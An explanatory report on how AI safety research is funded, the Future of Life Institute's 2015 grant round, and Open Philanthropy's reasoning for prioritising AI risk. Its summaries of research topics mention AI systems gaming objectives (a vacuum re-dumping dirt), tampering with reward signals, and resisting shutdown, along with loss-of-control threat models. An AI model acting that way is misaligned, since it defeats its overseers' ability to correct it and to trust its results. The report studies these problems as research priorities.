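# Funding AI safety research: how money is divided between ethics, controllability and value alignment, and how the priorities were justified

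## Three kinds of AI safety work and who pays for them

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. The harms range from a careless automated decision about one person to mass death or people permanently losing control over AI. The last two are called catastrophic risks. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies pay for the work, but they define it differently and nobody keeps common accounts, so it is hard to say how much money goes to ethics and how much to keeping AI systems under control.

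### Ethics, control and values

The research falls roughly into three kinds. Work on ethical impact covers how AI affects people and society, including fairness, rights, jobs, accountability and who gets to decide. Work on technical controllability covers whether people can test, understand, oversee, correct and stop an AI system, and the limits of doing so. Work on value alignment tries to make a system pursue what people intend or value. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, a 2015 announcement from a Boston nonprofit, summarizes the projects the institute chose to fund, which include a fairly pure example of each kind.

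Peter Asaro's project belongs under ethical impact. Asaro asked who should be held responsible when a self-driving car or a shopping assistant breaks a law or injures someone. Ordinary ideas of responsibility are hard to apply because the software is not a legal agent and the people who built it may have been unable to predict what it would do. Asaro promised a book with recommendations for policymakers rather than software.

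Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, had a grant for work on controllability. A typical planning system picks the action with the highest expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying each possible outcome's score by its probability and adding the results. This calculation includes only the outcomes the designers thought of. Dietterich proposed algorithms that detect when the world has changed in a way the designers did not anticipate. The system would then rule out unsafe actions before maximising expected utility, and ask a person for help.

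Owain Evans worked on value alignment. Existing algorithms inferred what people want from their choices, but assumed that people choose optimally. In practice people procrastinate and act on impulse, and an algorithm that ignores this will treat bad habits as preferences. Evans's team set out to build methods that allow for human error, and to check the inferred preferences against what people said they wanted.

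Other grants from the same round are much harder to classify. Paul Christiano argued that a person who approves every decision keeps control of a machine, but that approval gets slower and more expensive as the machine becomes more capable. A machine that pursues a goal unsupervised is efficient, but dangerous if the goal is wrong. Christiano proposed to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if the operator had been involved. Such a system is safe only if it predicts the operator's wishes correctly, which is a problem of value alignment. It is useful only if the operator can oversee work too complex to follow unaided, which is a problem of controllability. The grant therefore can't sensibly be divided between the two. Vincent Conitzer's project, an attempt to build an AI system that makes plausible moral judgements, is just as hard to assign to either ethics or alignment.

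All three kinds of work still attract money. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. The Corrigibility Research Fund plans to give at least $200,000 in 2026 for controllability work on AI systems that accept correction, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field by the grantmaking platform Manifund. OpenAI has promised $2 million to a research network that studies AI's effects on children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). These sums come from different funders with different aims, so they don't show how funding is divided overall.

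Most funders do not use these headings at all. The labels in the table come from Manifund's survey and from the funders' own descriptions.

| Funder | Main source of its money | How it divides its AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | Technical AI safety, security, field-building |
| OpenAI Foundation | A stake in OpenAI | Biological resilience, cyber-resilience, AI model safety, AI's impact on young people |
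| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Trustworthy AI, interpretability, multi-agent safety |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers | Loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, concentration of power, international agreements, gradual effects on human development |

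Field-building, in the first row, means spending on training, fellowships, events and new organisations instead of directly on research. It can support all three kinds of work, since a fellowship may produce an alignment researcher or a specialist in labour law. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, belongs mostly under controllability. "Security" is too vague a label to assign to any one kind.

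Any three-way split of the money depends on someone's judgment of what each grant is for, usually based on its title and a short abstract. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early count by the Centre for Effective Altruism, sorted projects by their abstracts and websites. It warned that some projects were probably in the wrong category, but that the large blocks of money were likely to be right. It seems fair to hold later counts to the same standard.

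### Who pays

Philanthropy is the most visible source of funding, because foundations publish their grants. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest giver. It is followed by a handful of funds that each depend on one or two technology fortunes, and by some pooled funds. The Astralis Foundation, for example, combines money from more than a dozen donors and refuses any from the major AI companies or their employees.

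Governments mostly pay through research councils and dedicated institutes. The US National Science Foundation put $20 million into a safety programme for 2023 and 2024, and the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. Both figures appear in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025.

AI companies fund safety research by making grants to outsiders and by employing safety researchers of their own. Some of the grants are in kind. Nvidia, for example, has committed computing power that it values at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Outsiders have to guess how much companies spend on their own researchers. *An Overview* estimated that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture would cost $32 million a year if they were charities,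 with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied a guess at each team's size by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, offices and computing. The calculation used a figure of 164 employees for Anthropic, so the method is much more useful today than the total.

The three sources of funding overlap. The American science programme got $5 million of its $20 million from Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million at the UK's AI Security Institute, has Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences among its backers. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a charity, but nearly all its wealth is a stake in an AI company, so its grants could be counted as either philanthropy or company money.

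### How funders choose

Public funders traditionally award research money through peer review. The funder publishes a request for proposals, which names the research it wants, and outside specialists score the proposals. The National Science Foundation works this way. A small private call in 2026 on grantmaking.ai, a Manifund project, gives a sense of the odds: 581 applications arrived, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared $1 million.

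Large foundations rely more on the judgement of programme officers, the staff who investigate and recommend grants. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the officer who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes officers who also spot gaps in the field, recruit founders to fill them and then fund the results. It estimates that a new officer would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year and might well direct over $100 million.

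That is a lot of money to depend on one person's time, and a commenter who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund replied sharply to the post. The fund hires part-time evaluators, gives them a month or two, and moves millions of dollars to groups that look good and seem short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same instead of leaving money idle, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that some of the groups wanted a wider range of donors, some could use more money but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar, and some were waiting to be investigated. The first two reasons concern merit or strategy, but by citing the queue, the grantmaker more or less conceded that staff time partly determines where the money goes in any given year.

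In regranting, a funder avoids the queue by giving a budget to chosen individuals, who make grants on their own judgement. Manifund's Falcon Fund works this way. Marcus Abramovitch leads it and has $500,000 to give, mostly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000, with decisions in about a week. A regranter can back an unusual project that a committee would have rejected, but has nobody to argue against a bad choice.

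A funder can also pay for a specified result, either by contracting a chosen supplier to deliver it or by offering a prize to whoever achieves it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, in which outsiders would look for security risks before a new model goes into use. Contracts and prizes suit goals that anyone can recognise once they are reached, such as carrying out an inspection. It is much less clear what a funder would write into a contract for "an AI system that shares human values", which may be one reason why alignment money tends to go to people and organisations instead.

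### Commitments, awards and spending

Newspapers mix up three quantities when they report AI safety funding. A commitment is a promise to give, sometimes with no recipient or date. An award is a decision to give a particular sum to a particular recipient. Spending is what the recipient uses in a given year on salaries, computing and other costs.

In January 2015 Elon Musk committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute's AI safety programme. That summer the institute chose 37 teams to receive about $7 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy, and kept $4 million of the programme back for later. The teams had up to three years to use their grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism assumed that they spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016 (about $2.6 million), 31% in 2017 (about $2.2 million) and the rest afterwards. The programme's contribution to AI safety in 2015 was therefore $10 million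 if one counts commitments, about $7 million if one counts grants awarded, and zero if one counts assumed spending.

The gaps are far wider at the OpenAI Foundation, which held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, meaning ways to reduce AI's risks, but it had given no timetable when it announced its first awards, as The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted. In March 2026 it made a nearer-term pledge of $1 billion, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026). By late September it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures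 Manifund takes from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy. Approvals had reached $1 billion by early December, according to a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The foundation awarded about $41 million in all of 2025. These sums cover all its programmes, including disease research, and as of November 1, 2026 it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

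Grants that run for several years also distort annual totals. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million to a research centre in Berkeley to cover five years, and *An Overview* attributes the large yearly swings in the funder's totals to grants of this sort. In a year with a low total, every laboratory may still be fully funded by earlier grants.

### What the totals leave out

Even two people who both count awards can reach very different totals, because they include different kinds of work. *An Overview* restricts "AI safety" to work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk, the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. It leaves out jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. That is defensible for its purpose, but it excludes most ethical-impact work from the count. The Centre for Effective Altruism used a similar restriction in 2017 and also excluded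 people who worked on the verification, control or transparency of software for other reasons, which leaves out some controllability research too.

Estimates of how much universities contribute depend heavily on which academics are counted. *An Overview* put the yearly amount between $220,000 and $64 million. The low figure counts only academics with ties to effective altruism, the charity movement from which many AI safety funders come, and the high one adds academics outside it. Its final estimate was about $1 million in a normal year.

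A single funder can also have several totals. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Its public grants list shows $324 million for its main AI fund that year, and Manifund counts $409 million by adding a second fund for catastrophic risks. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) relays to the university's researchers a 2026 Coefficient Giving call for proposals, which offers $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Such work would ordinarily count as research on ethical impact, but it fits none of the headings behind the $351 million.

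Estimates of safety funding can also include too much. In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The grants were unrestricted, and the recipients work on strengthening local communities, not on safety research. Money that passes from one fund to another can also be counted twice, because both funds will list it. About half the income of the Long-Term Future Fund, for years a leading source of small grants, came from Open Philanthropy.

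This affects the most common comparison, between the field's size a decade ago and its size now. The Centre for Effective Altruism put spending at $6.56 million in 2016 and made what it called a very loose guess of $10.5 million for 2017; *An Overview* cites the 2017 figure as about $9 million. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The growth is clearly large, but calling it hundredfold would be too precise, because the figures measure different things. The 2017 figure is an estimate of one year's spending by every organisation explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from AI, whereas the 2026 figure is one funder's expected commitments, including grants meant to last several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress.

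## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute issued AI safety's first formal request for proposals in 2015. It published its research topics, its selection criteria and the size of every award, so readers can compare the research it requested with the research it funded.

### From a conference to a call for proposals

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for a three-day conference, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). They included AI researchers from universities and companies, as well as lawyers and economists. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, paid for the event.

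The discussions produced an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and a longer document listing research topics, both titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter's signatories agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, and that researchers could start on it now. The letter doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, which probably made it easier to sign. More than 8,000 people signed it, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Geoffrey Hinton of Google.

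Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, then committed $10 million. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The signatures were good evidence that safety research had become respectable, but they did not show how much it should cost or which topics should come first. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that helped to organise the conference, reported that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

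The call for proposals went out on January 22 and offered about $6 million of Musk's money. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), applicants had to show that their work would make AI more robust or beneficial. Capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, was ineligible. The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable, including work on near-term problems that looked like a first step toward that goal. Reviewers rated each proposal by its expected benefit per dollar and could support one that was unlikely to succeed if its potential benefit was large enough.

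The institute also wanted projects that the National Science Foundation or a corporate laboratory would probably turn down as too speculative, long-term or uncommercial. This is an argument from neglectedness, the idea that a shortage of money and effort on a problem is a reason to fund it.

### What the priorities document asked for

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) splits the topics into short-term and long-term. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at Oxford, and Max Tegmark is an MIT physicist and the institute's president.

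The first short-term topic was economics. AI could increase inequality and unemployment, and economists disagreed about how much. The document therefore called for forecasts of which jobs machines would take over first, and for research on policies such as retraining and a basic income. It also called for better economic indicators, since output per person might be a poor measure of how well off people are in a heavily automated economy.

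The reason for funding work on law and ethics was that existing rules fit autonomous machines badly. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, manufacturers might still face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths, and a technology that saves lives could fail for legal reasons. Other questions concerned privacy, the professional duties of computer scientists, and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them.

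The third short-term topic, computer science, had four parts:

- **Verification** means proving that a system meets a formal requirement. The proof has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies this requirement".
- **Validity** concerns what can go wrong despite such a proof. The assumptions may be false, or the requirement may be a bad one. A robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible can dump its container and clean up the same dirt again and again.
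- **Security** means stopping outsiders from manipulating a system. It matters more as AI takes on critical jobs and attackers gain more from breaking in.
- **Control** means that people can still step in after a system has started to operate, for example when a self-driving car hands over to its driver.

The long-term topics came under the same four headings but concerned AI that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues argued that few researchers could confidently call the probability of such AI negligible, though they didn't claim it was likely. They pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. A non-negligible risk was enough to justify a modest investment in research, they argued, just as it justifies insuring a home against fire.

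Insurance is an imperfect comparison because a policy pays a known sum after a fire, while nobody can promise that a given research project will reduce the risk from AI. A funder would also need some reason to think the research will work. Even then, the argument supports having a budget for long-term safety but doesn't help to divide it.

The document gave more specific reasons for the individual long-term topics. Verification gets harder if a machine can rewrite itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, so a machine can't straightforwardly use proofs to certify a successor that reasons in the same way. The document placed value alignment under validity. Nobody can write out human values in full, and a capable system trained on rewards might learn to tamper with the reward signal. One possible answer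 is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's preferences from what they do.

Research on long-term security included "containers" for systems whose behaviour people don't trust. Research on long-term control addressed the problem that a system with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off. Researchers call a system without this tendency corrigible, and the paper described both theoretical and practical work on corrigibility as feasible. It also included research on an "intelligence explosion", or rapid and sustained self-improvement, but quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who were mostly sceptical of the idea.

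The document gave a reason for every topic but didn't rank them. The call suggested a rough split of 50% for computer science, 20% for policy, 15% for law, ethics and economics, and 15% for education. It gave no argument for these percentages, and the final split was to depend on the applications.

### Who got the money

Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million. Sixteen reviewers assessed the proposals, and on July 1, 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced 37 winners. It put the total awarded at $7.1 million, but the awards it listed add up to $6,704,830, about 6% of the amount requested.

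The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a policy centre run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another 32 awards went to research projects. They averaged about $149,000 and ranged from $20,000 to Russell's $342,727. The remaining four paid for conferences and education.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, partly to help a young field grow. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, explains what the money changed. Under the terms of Musk's $6 million donation, the institute had to pay out $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted equal sums each year, so funding any one-year project would have left money unspent in the second and third years. The extra grant eased this problem and let the panel fund every proposal it had judged to be among the strongest.

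GiveWell also had criticisms. The call for proposals had given $100,000 as the approximate minimum, but on the advice of the first-round reviewers, the institute told finalists that proposals below that figure had a better chance. Ten of the 32 project grants were below it. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and GiveWell suspected that the small budgets were one reason. It thought this might also explain why the round funded so little work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Only Fuxin Li's and Kaj Sotala's project summaries mention deep learning, and their grants totaled about $142,000. In hindsight this was a serious gap, since deep learning is the method behind today's most capable systems.

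Several winners had helped choose the topics. Russell drafted the priorities document, and five other recipients (Thomas Dietterich, David Parkes, Heather Roff, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman) gave feedback on it. These six received about $1.18 million. Russell and Rossi, who had the two largest project grants, also sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. Some overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field, and outside reviewers assessed the proposals confidentially. GiveWell, which disclosed its own social and professional ties to several applicants, thought the panel had chosen proposals based on quality.

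### Ethics, controllability and alignment

The institute grouped its awards by type of grant, so the categories below are this report's own. They are based on what each project aimed to improve, according to its published summary. A grant counts as controllability if it was meant to help people predict, check, explain, secure or constrain AI systems. It counts as value alignment if it concerned a system's goals or its understanding of what people want. Grants for law, policy, economic life or professional conduct count as ethical impact. The last row covers grants for forecasting, priority-setting, and general training and workshops, which could serve all three purposes.

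| Kind | Grants | Total | Share | Recipients, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical controllability | 13 | $2,043,794 | 30% | Liang 255, Ermon 250, Dietterich 200, Parkes 200, Platzer 200, Veloso 200, Steunebrink 197, Ziebart 134, Li 122, Aiken 101, Rubinstein 99, Weller 50, Kumar 37 |
| Value alignment | 10 | $1,763,089 | 26% | Russell 343, Rossi 275, Fallenstein 250, Evans 227, Conitzer 200, Weld 200, Ouyang 100, Herd 98, Christiano 50, Sotala 20 |
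| Ethical impact: policy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% | Bostrom 1,500 |
| Ethical impact: all other grants | 6 | $724,210 | 11% | Wellman 200, Roff 137, Wooldridge 125, Asaro 117, Webb 76, Vardi 69 |
| Serving all three | 7 | $673,737 | 10% | Wallach 180, Cotton-Barratt 120, Salamon 112, Baum 100, Steinhardt 88, Grace 49, Selman 25 |

Ethical impact is the largest of the three kinds, at 33% of the money, if it includes Bostrom's centre, and the smallest, at 11%, if it doesn't. The rule includes the centre because the centre planned to develop policies for governments and companies, but those policies were about machines that exceed human abilities, not about fairness or privacy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) also described the grant as money for "policy and technical research" and expected mathematicians and computer scientists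 on the team. 11% is probably the better figure for how much went to ethics in the everyday sense.

Conitzer's, Rossi's and Daniel Weld's projects all aimed to build moral rules into software, so they could as easily count as ethics. This report counts them as alignment because they aimed to produce better-behaved machines. Moving their $675,000 to ethical impact would cut the alignment total to $1.09 million and raise the ethical impact total, which would still exclude the centre, to $1.40 million.

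The border between alignment and controllability is just as uncertain. Three alignment grants, totaling $398,400, could also be counted as controllability. Benja Fallenstein's project included models of machines that accept correction, Seth Herd's studied whether a brain-like system's motivations would drift as it learned, and Christiano's fits both categories. Bas Steunebrink's project, on keeping self-improving machines within limits, could be moved from controllability to alignment.

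None of these borderline cases affects the total for technical work, which is $3.8 million, or 57% of the money. That is close to the 50% suggested for computer science in the call. Policy received 22%, against a suggested 20%, and law, ethics and economics received 11%, against 15%. Education fell well short of its suggested share, with two training programmes receiving 3% between them. The published record doesn't show whether the good applications happened to arrive in roughly these proportions or the expected split guided the panel.

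Open Philanthropy defended funding many different topics, arguing that nobody could yet know which research would matter once AI became dangerous. It had low confidence about which directions were most promising, but those it favored were mostly about controllability: making systems transparent, robust in unfamiliar settings and able to estimate their own uncertainty.

### When to work on distant problems

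Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, received $119,670 to study how the field should divide its effort between near and distant problems. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models the same trade-off, although it doesn't credit the grant. The report compares safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at its arrival in 20 to 70 years ("later").

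Suppose researchers will put 100 person-years into the early problem before they need a solution, and 1,000 into the later one. An extra person-year adds 1% to the first total and 0.1% to the second. In the model, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort, so every doubling helps equally. The extra year therefore raises the chance of success ten times as much for the early problem as for the later one, provided that AI arrives early.

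Two adjustments follow. An early arrival is less probable, and if it is only 0.22 times as probable as a later one, the advantage falls from 10 to 2.2. But researchers are near-sighted: they have a better idea of what will be useful soon than of what will be useful in 50 years. If that makes early-problem work 1.5 times as relevant, the advantage rises again:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The person-years are invented, but the three ratios are the median guesses of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues. By those guesses, a little extra work on the early problem is worth about three times as much as the same amount of work on the later one.

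The model favors funding work on problems that will need solving soon over distant ones, even if few people work on the distant ones today. It measures neglect by all the work a problem will receive before a solution is needed. A distant problem may get a great deal of attention later, but only people working now can help with an early one, so the early problem is more neglected.

Early work on a distant problem can still be valuable if it attracts others. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that it does, and that effort on both problems grows exponentially. A 1% boost today then remains a 1% boost until the deadline, so the value of extra work depends on how much has already been done. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the earlier one. This makes work on the earlier problem 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, times as valuable as work on the later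 one, so later-problem work is about one and a half times as valuable. The later problem still comes out ahead because it is more probable, even though it has received more work.

These results rest on very rough guesses. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities and five estimated each of the other ratios, and their estimates varied widely. In the first model, using the lowest guess for every ratio makes work on the later problem about eight times as valuable as work on the early one, while using the highest makes work on the early problem about 150 times as valuable. With the other two ratios kept at their medians, the model's conclusion reverses if the later problem will receive less than three times as much work as the early one. Cotton-Barratt accepted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could change the answer, and concluded only that the field might be underinvesting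 in early scenarios.

The logarithm is also open to doubt. It suits a problem whose difficulty is almost completely unknown, but if a solution needs more work than anyone could finish within 20 years, an extra year on the early problem achieves very little.

Cotton-Barratt announced the report in a forum post with the same title, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, where a commenter suggested that there might be unmistakable warning signs on the way to superhuman AI. Such signs would bring people and money to the early problem, making it less neglected than it is in the model. Something like this has happened, as funding has already grown enormously in the "soon" period, which runs until about 2035. That growth weakens the case for early-problem work, but AI's progress since 2015 strengthens it, because it has probably raised the chance that superhuman AI will arrive early.

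The funded project seems to have done more to improve the questions than to answer them. Cotton-Barratt's (2017) slides, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, had a stated focus on "framing, not answers" and listed what funders didn't know, such as when advanced AI would arrive, how suddenly, and who would build it. In a later Future of Life Institute interview, *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Cotton-Barratt warned that work on long-term scenarios might prove "completely confused" because researchers had imagined the wrong kind of machine.

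### Results and later grants

The institute paid out roughly $2.6 million in first instalments during 2015. Open Philanthropy (2017) reviewed the results a year and a half into the projects, when the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These counts measure the researchers' activity, not whether AI became safer, and some of the work would have happened anyway.

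Open Philanthropy tried to assess what difference the grants had made. Dewey, who had helped to run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have gone ahead without the competition. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy doubted it would have wanted to fund any of the six policy and strategy projects. It had little confidence in these judgments, because nobody had examined the projects in depth and Dewey was partly evaluating his own work.

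About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy added its money. Judging by their first-year reports, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The reviewers were surprised at how cheap many of the projects were. A number of three-year grants averaged about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers expected one graduate student to cost.

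According to the review, Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as safety research without changing it. This is a problem for the table above, which sorts grants by their summaries. A project that promises to make AI more reliable might address an open problem in controllability, or it might be ordinary computer science presented as safety research.

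The programme may have had its largest effect on other funders. A National Science Foundation official contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell had more influence over government research calls than it had thought.

The institute opened a second competition in 2018. It now makes fewer but larger grants. Eight are listed for 2025, totaling $7.08 million, an average of $885,000 compared with about $181,000 in 2015. The 2025 total is close to that of the first round, but the field has grown. Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 is almost 58 times the institute's total.

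## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving: choosing AI as a cause

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute money specifically for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which added to that money, had to choose its own causes. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It could have spent Good Ventures' money on farm animals, immigration policy or malaria instead, so it had to explain why AI deserved a share, which it did in 2015 and 2016. Much of that reasoning still guides the organization, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

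### The 2015 report

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) was a "shallow overview", meaning that staff stopped after a fixed time even if questions remained. It covered two main dangers. People might lose control of a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal, or someone might use such a system as a weapon or for social control. GiveWell thought misuse might matter as much as loss of control, although the organisations most active in the field had concentrated on the latter. It had not looked closely at unemployment caused by AI.

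The case for worrying about loss of control rested largely on comparisons. Humans dominate other species, probably because of their intelligence, so more intelligent machines might dominate humans. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe by checking a few well-understood properties, but nobody had a comparable list for a machine that acts in many settings. GiveWell also had the impression that machine learning had made much more progress on helping machines acquire knowledge than on giving them suitable goals.

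GiveWell acknowledged gaps in this case. AI might develop as a set of narrow tools, such as programs that read scientific papers and propose experiments, long before anyone built a general agent that made its own plans. Progress might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of good tournament players to beating everyone. GiveWell concluded that it makes sense to prepare when the stakes are this large and the uncertainty this deep.

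One of GiveWell's arguments was weak. GiveWell didn't know whether the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter were really worried about losing control of AI. If they were, that was a reason to take the danger seriously. If they weren't, they had probably signed without thinking much about the question, and GiveWell treated this as a reason for concern too. But if experts haven't thought about a danger, that is evidence that it is neglected, not that it is real.

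GiveWell also had a political reason to prefer technical research. It worried that funding the field might lead to regulation, which it considered premature. It thought this unlikely on balance, and guessed that technical work was especially unlikely to lead to regulation, compared with work in law, policy, ethics and social science. A funder with this worry would lean towards controllability and alignment even if research on ethical impact were equally useful.

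### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who led the project, set out the case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the foundation's three criteria for choosing causes: importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the amount of good or harm at stake, and tractability is how far people can do anything useful about the problem.

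The argument for AI's importance began with "transformative AI", which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky was moderately confident that it had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but thought it might cause a global catastrophe through misuse or through an accident, such as a system pursuing a badly specified goal or failing to detect that its circumstances had changed.

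An invented example shows how such small probabilities can outweigh more familiar problems. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of causing a disaster that kills a billion people. The chance of the disaster is then

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or one in 200, and the expected toll is five million deaths. With a 1% chance of arrival, the expected toll falls to 500,000. Karnofsky gave figures for the arrival of transformative AI but none for a disaster. He thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, and that people in the field disagreed greatly about the risk. His conclusion that AI was "something of an outlier in terms of importance" therefore depended on a number that nobody had.

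Neglectedness was easier to show. GiveWell had found that the two best-established organisations in the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Karnofsky added that few people at such groups had much experience of mainstream AI research, and that mainstream researchers had little incentive to study the risks. Musk was now putting his time into OpenAI, a nonprofit at that point, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He conceded that the well-funded AI laboratories might do all the relevant work themselves.

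Karnofsky had long doubted that the problem was tractable, mainly because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work on something so distant could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because he came to think it might arrive within 20 years, which made current research more likely to apply to it. He had also learned from researchers about problems that people could start on at once, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its own reward signal. Funding the research would also increase the number of capable people thinking about the risks, even if the research itself failed.

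That last argument makes the tractability test very hard to fail, because almost any research trains somebody. The argument justifies a grant only if there is some reason to think the people trained will eventually succeed.

The same three criteria counted against work on jobs and inequality. Karnofsky was "tentatively less likely" to fund it because he expected the harm to develop gradually, to fall short of a global catastrophe, and to be somewhat less neglected. Gradual harm gives people time to respond, though they may not use it. The catastrophe criterion did more to exclude ethical-impact work, because a foundation focused on global catastrophes will give low priority to harms that are certain and widespread but limited.

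Karnofsky's team tried to find people who disagreed, asking 35 AI researchers for a conversation and speaking to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be very sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations probably understated the opposition. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations, since the foundation's closest advisers and the effective altruism community already shared its concern. One of those advisers was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

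### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky called the decision a bet, in keeping with what the foundation calls hits-based giving. A hits-based funder accepts that most of its grants may fail, because a few very large successes can make up for them. Suppose it makes ten grants of $1 million each. If nine achieve nothing and the tenth does as much good as $30 million of ordinary grants, the funder has still done three times as much good as it would have by spending the $10 million on ordinary grants.

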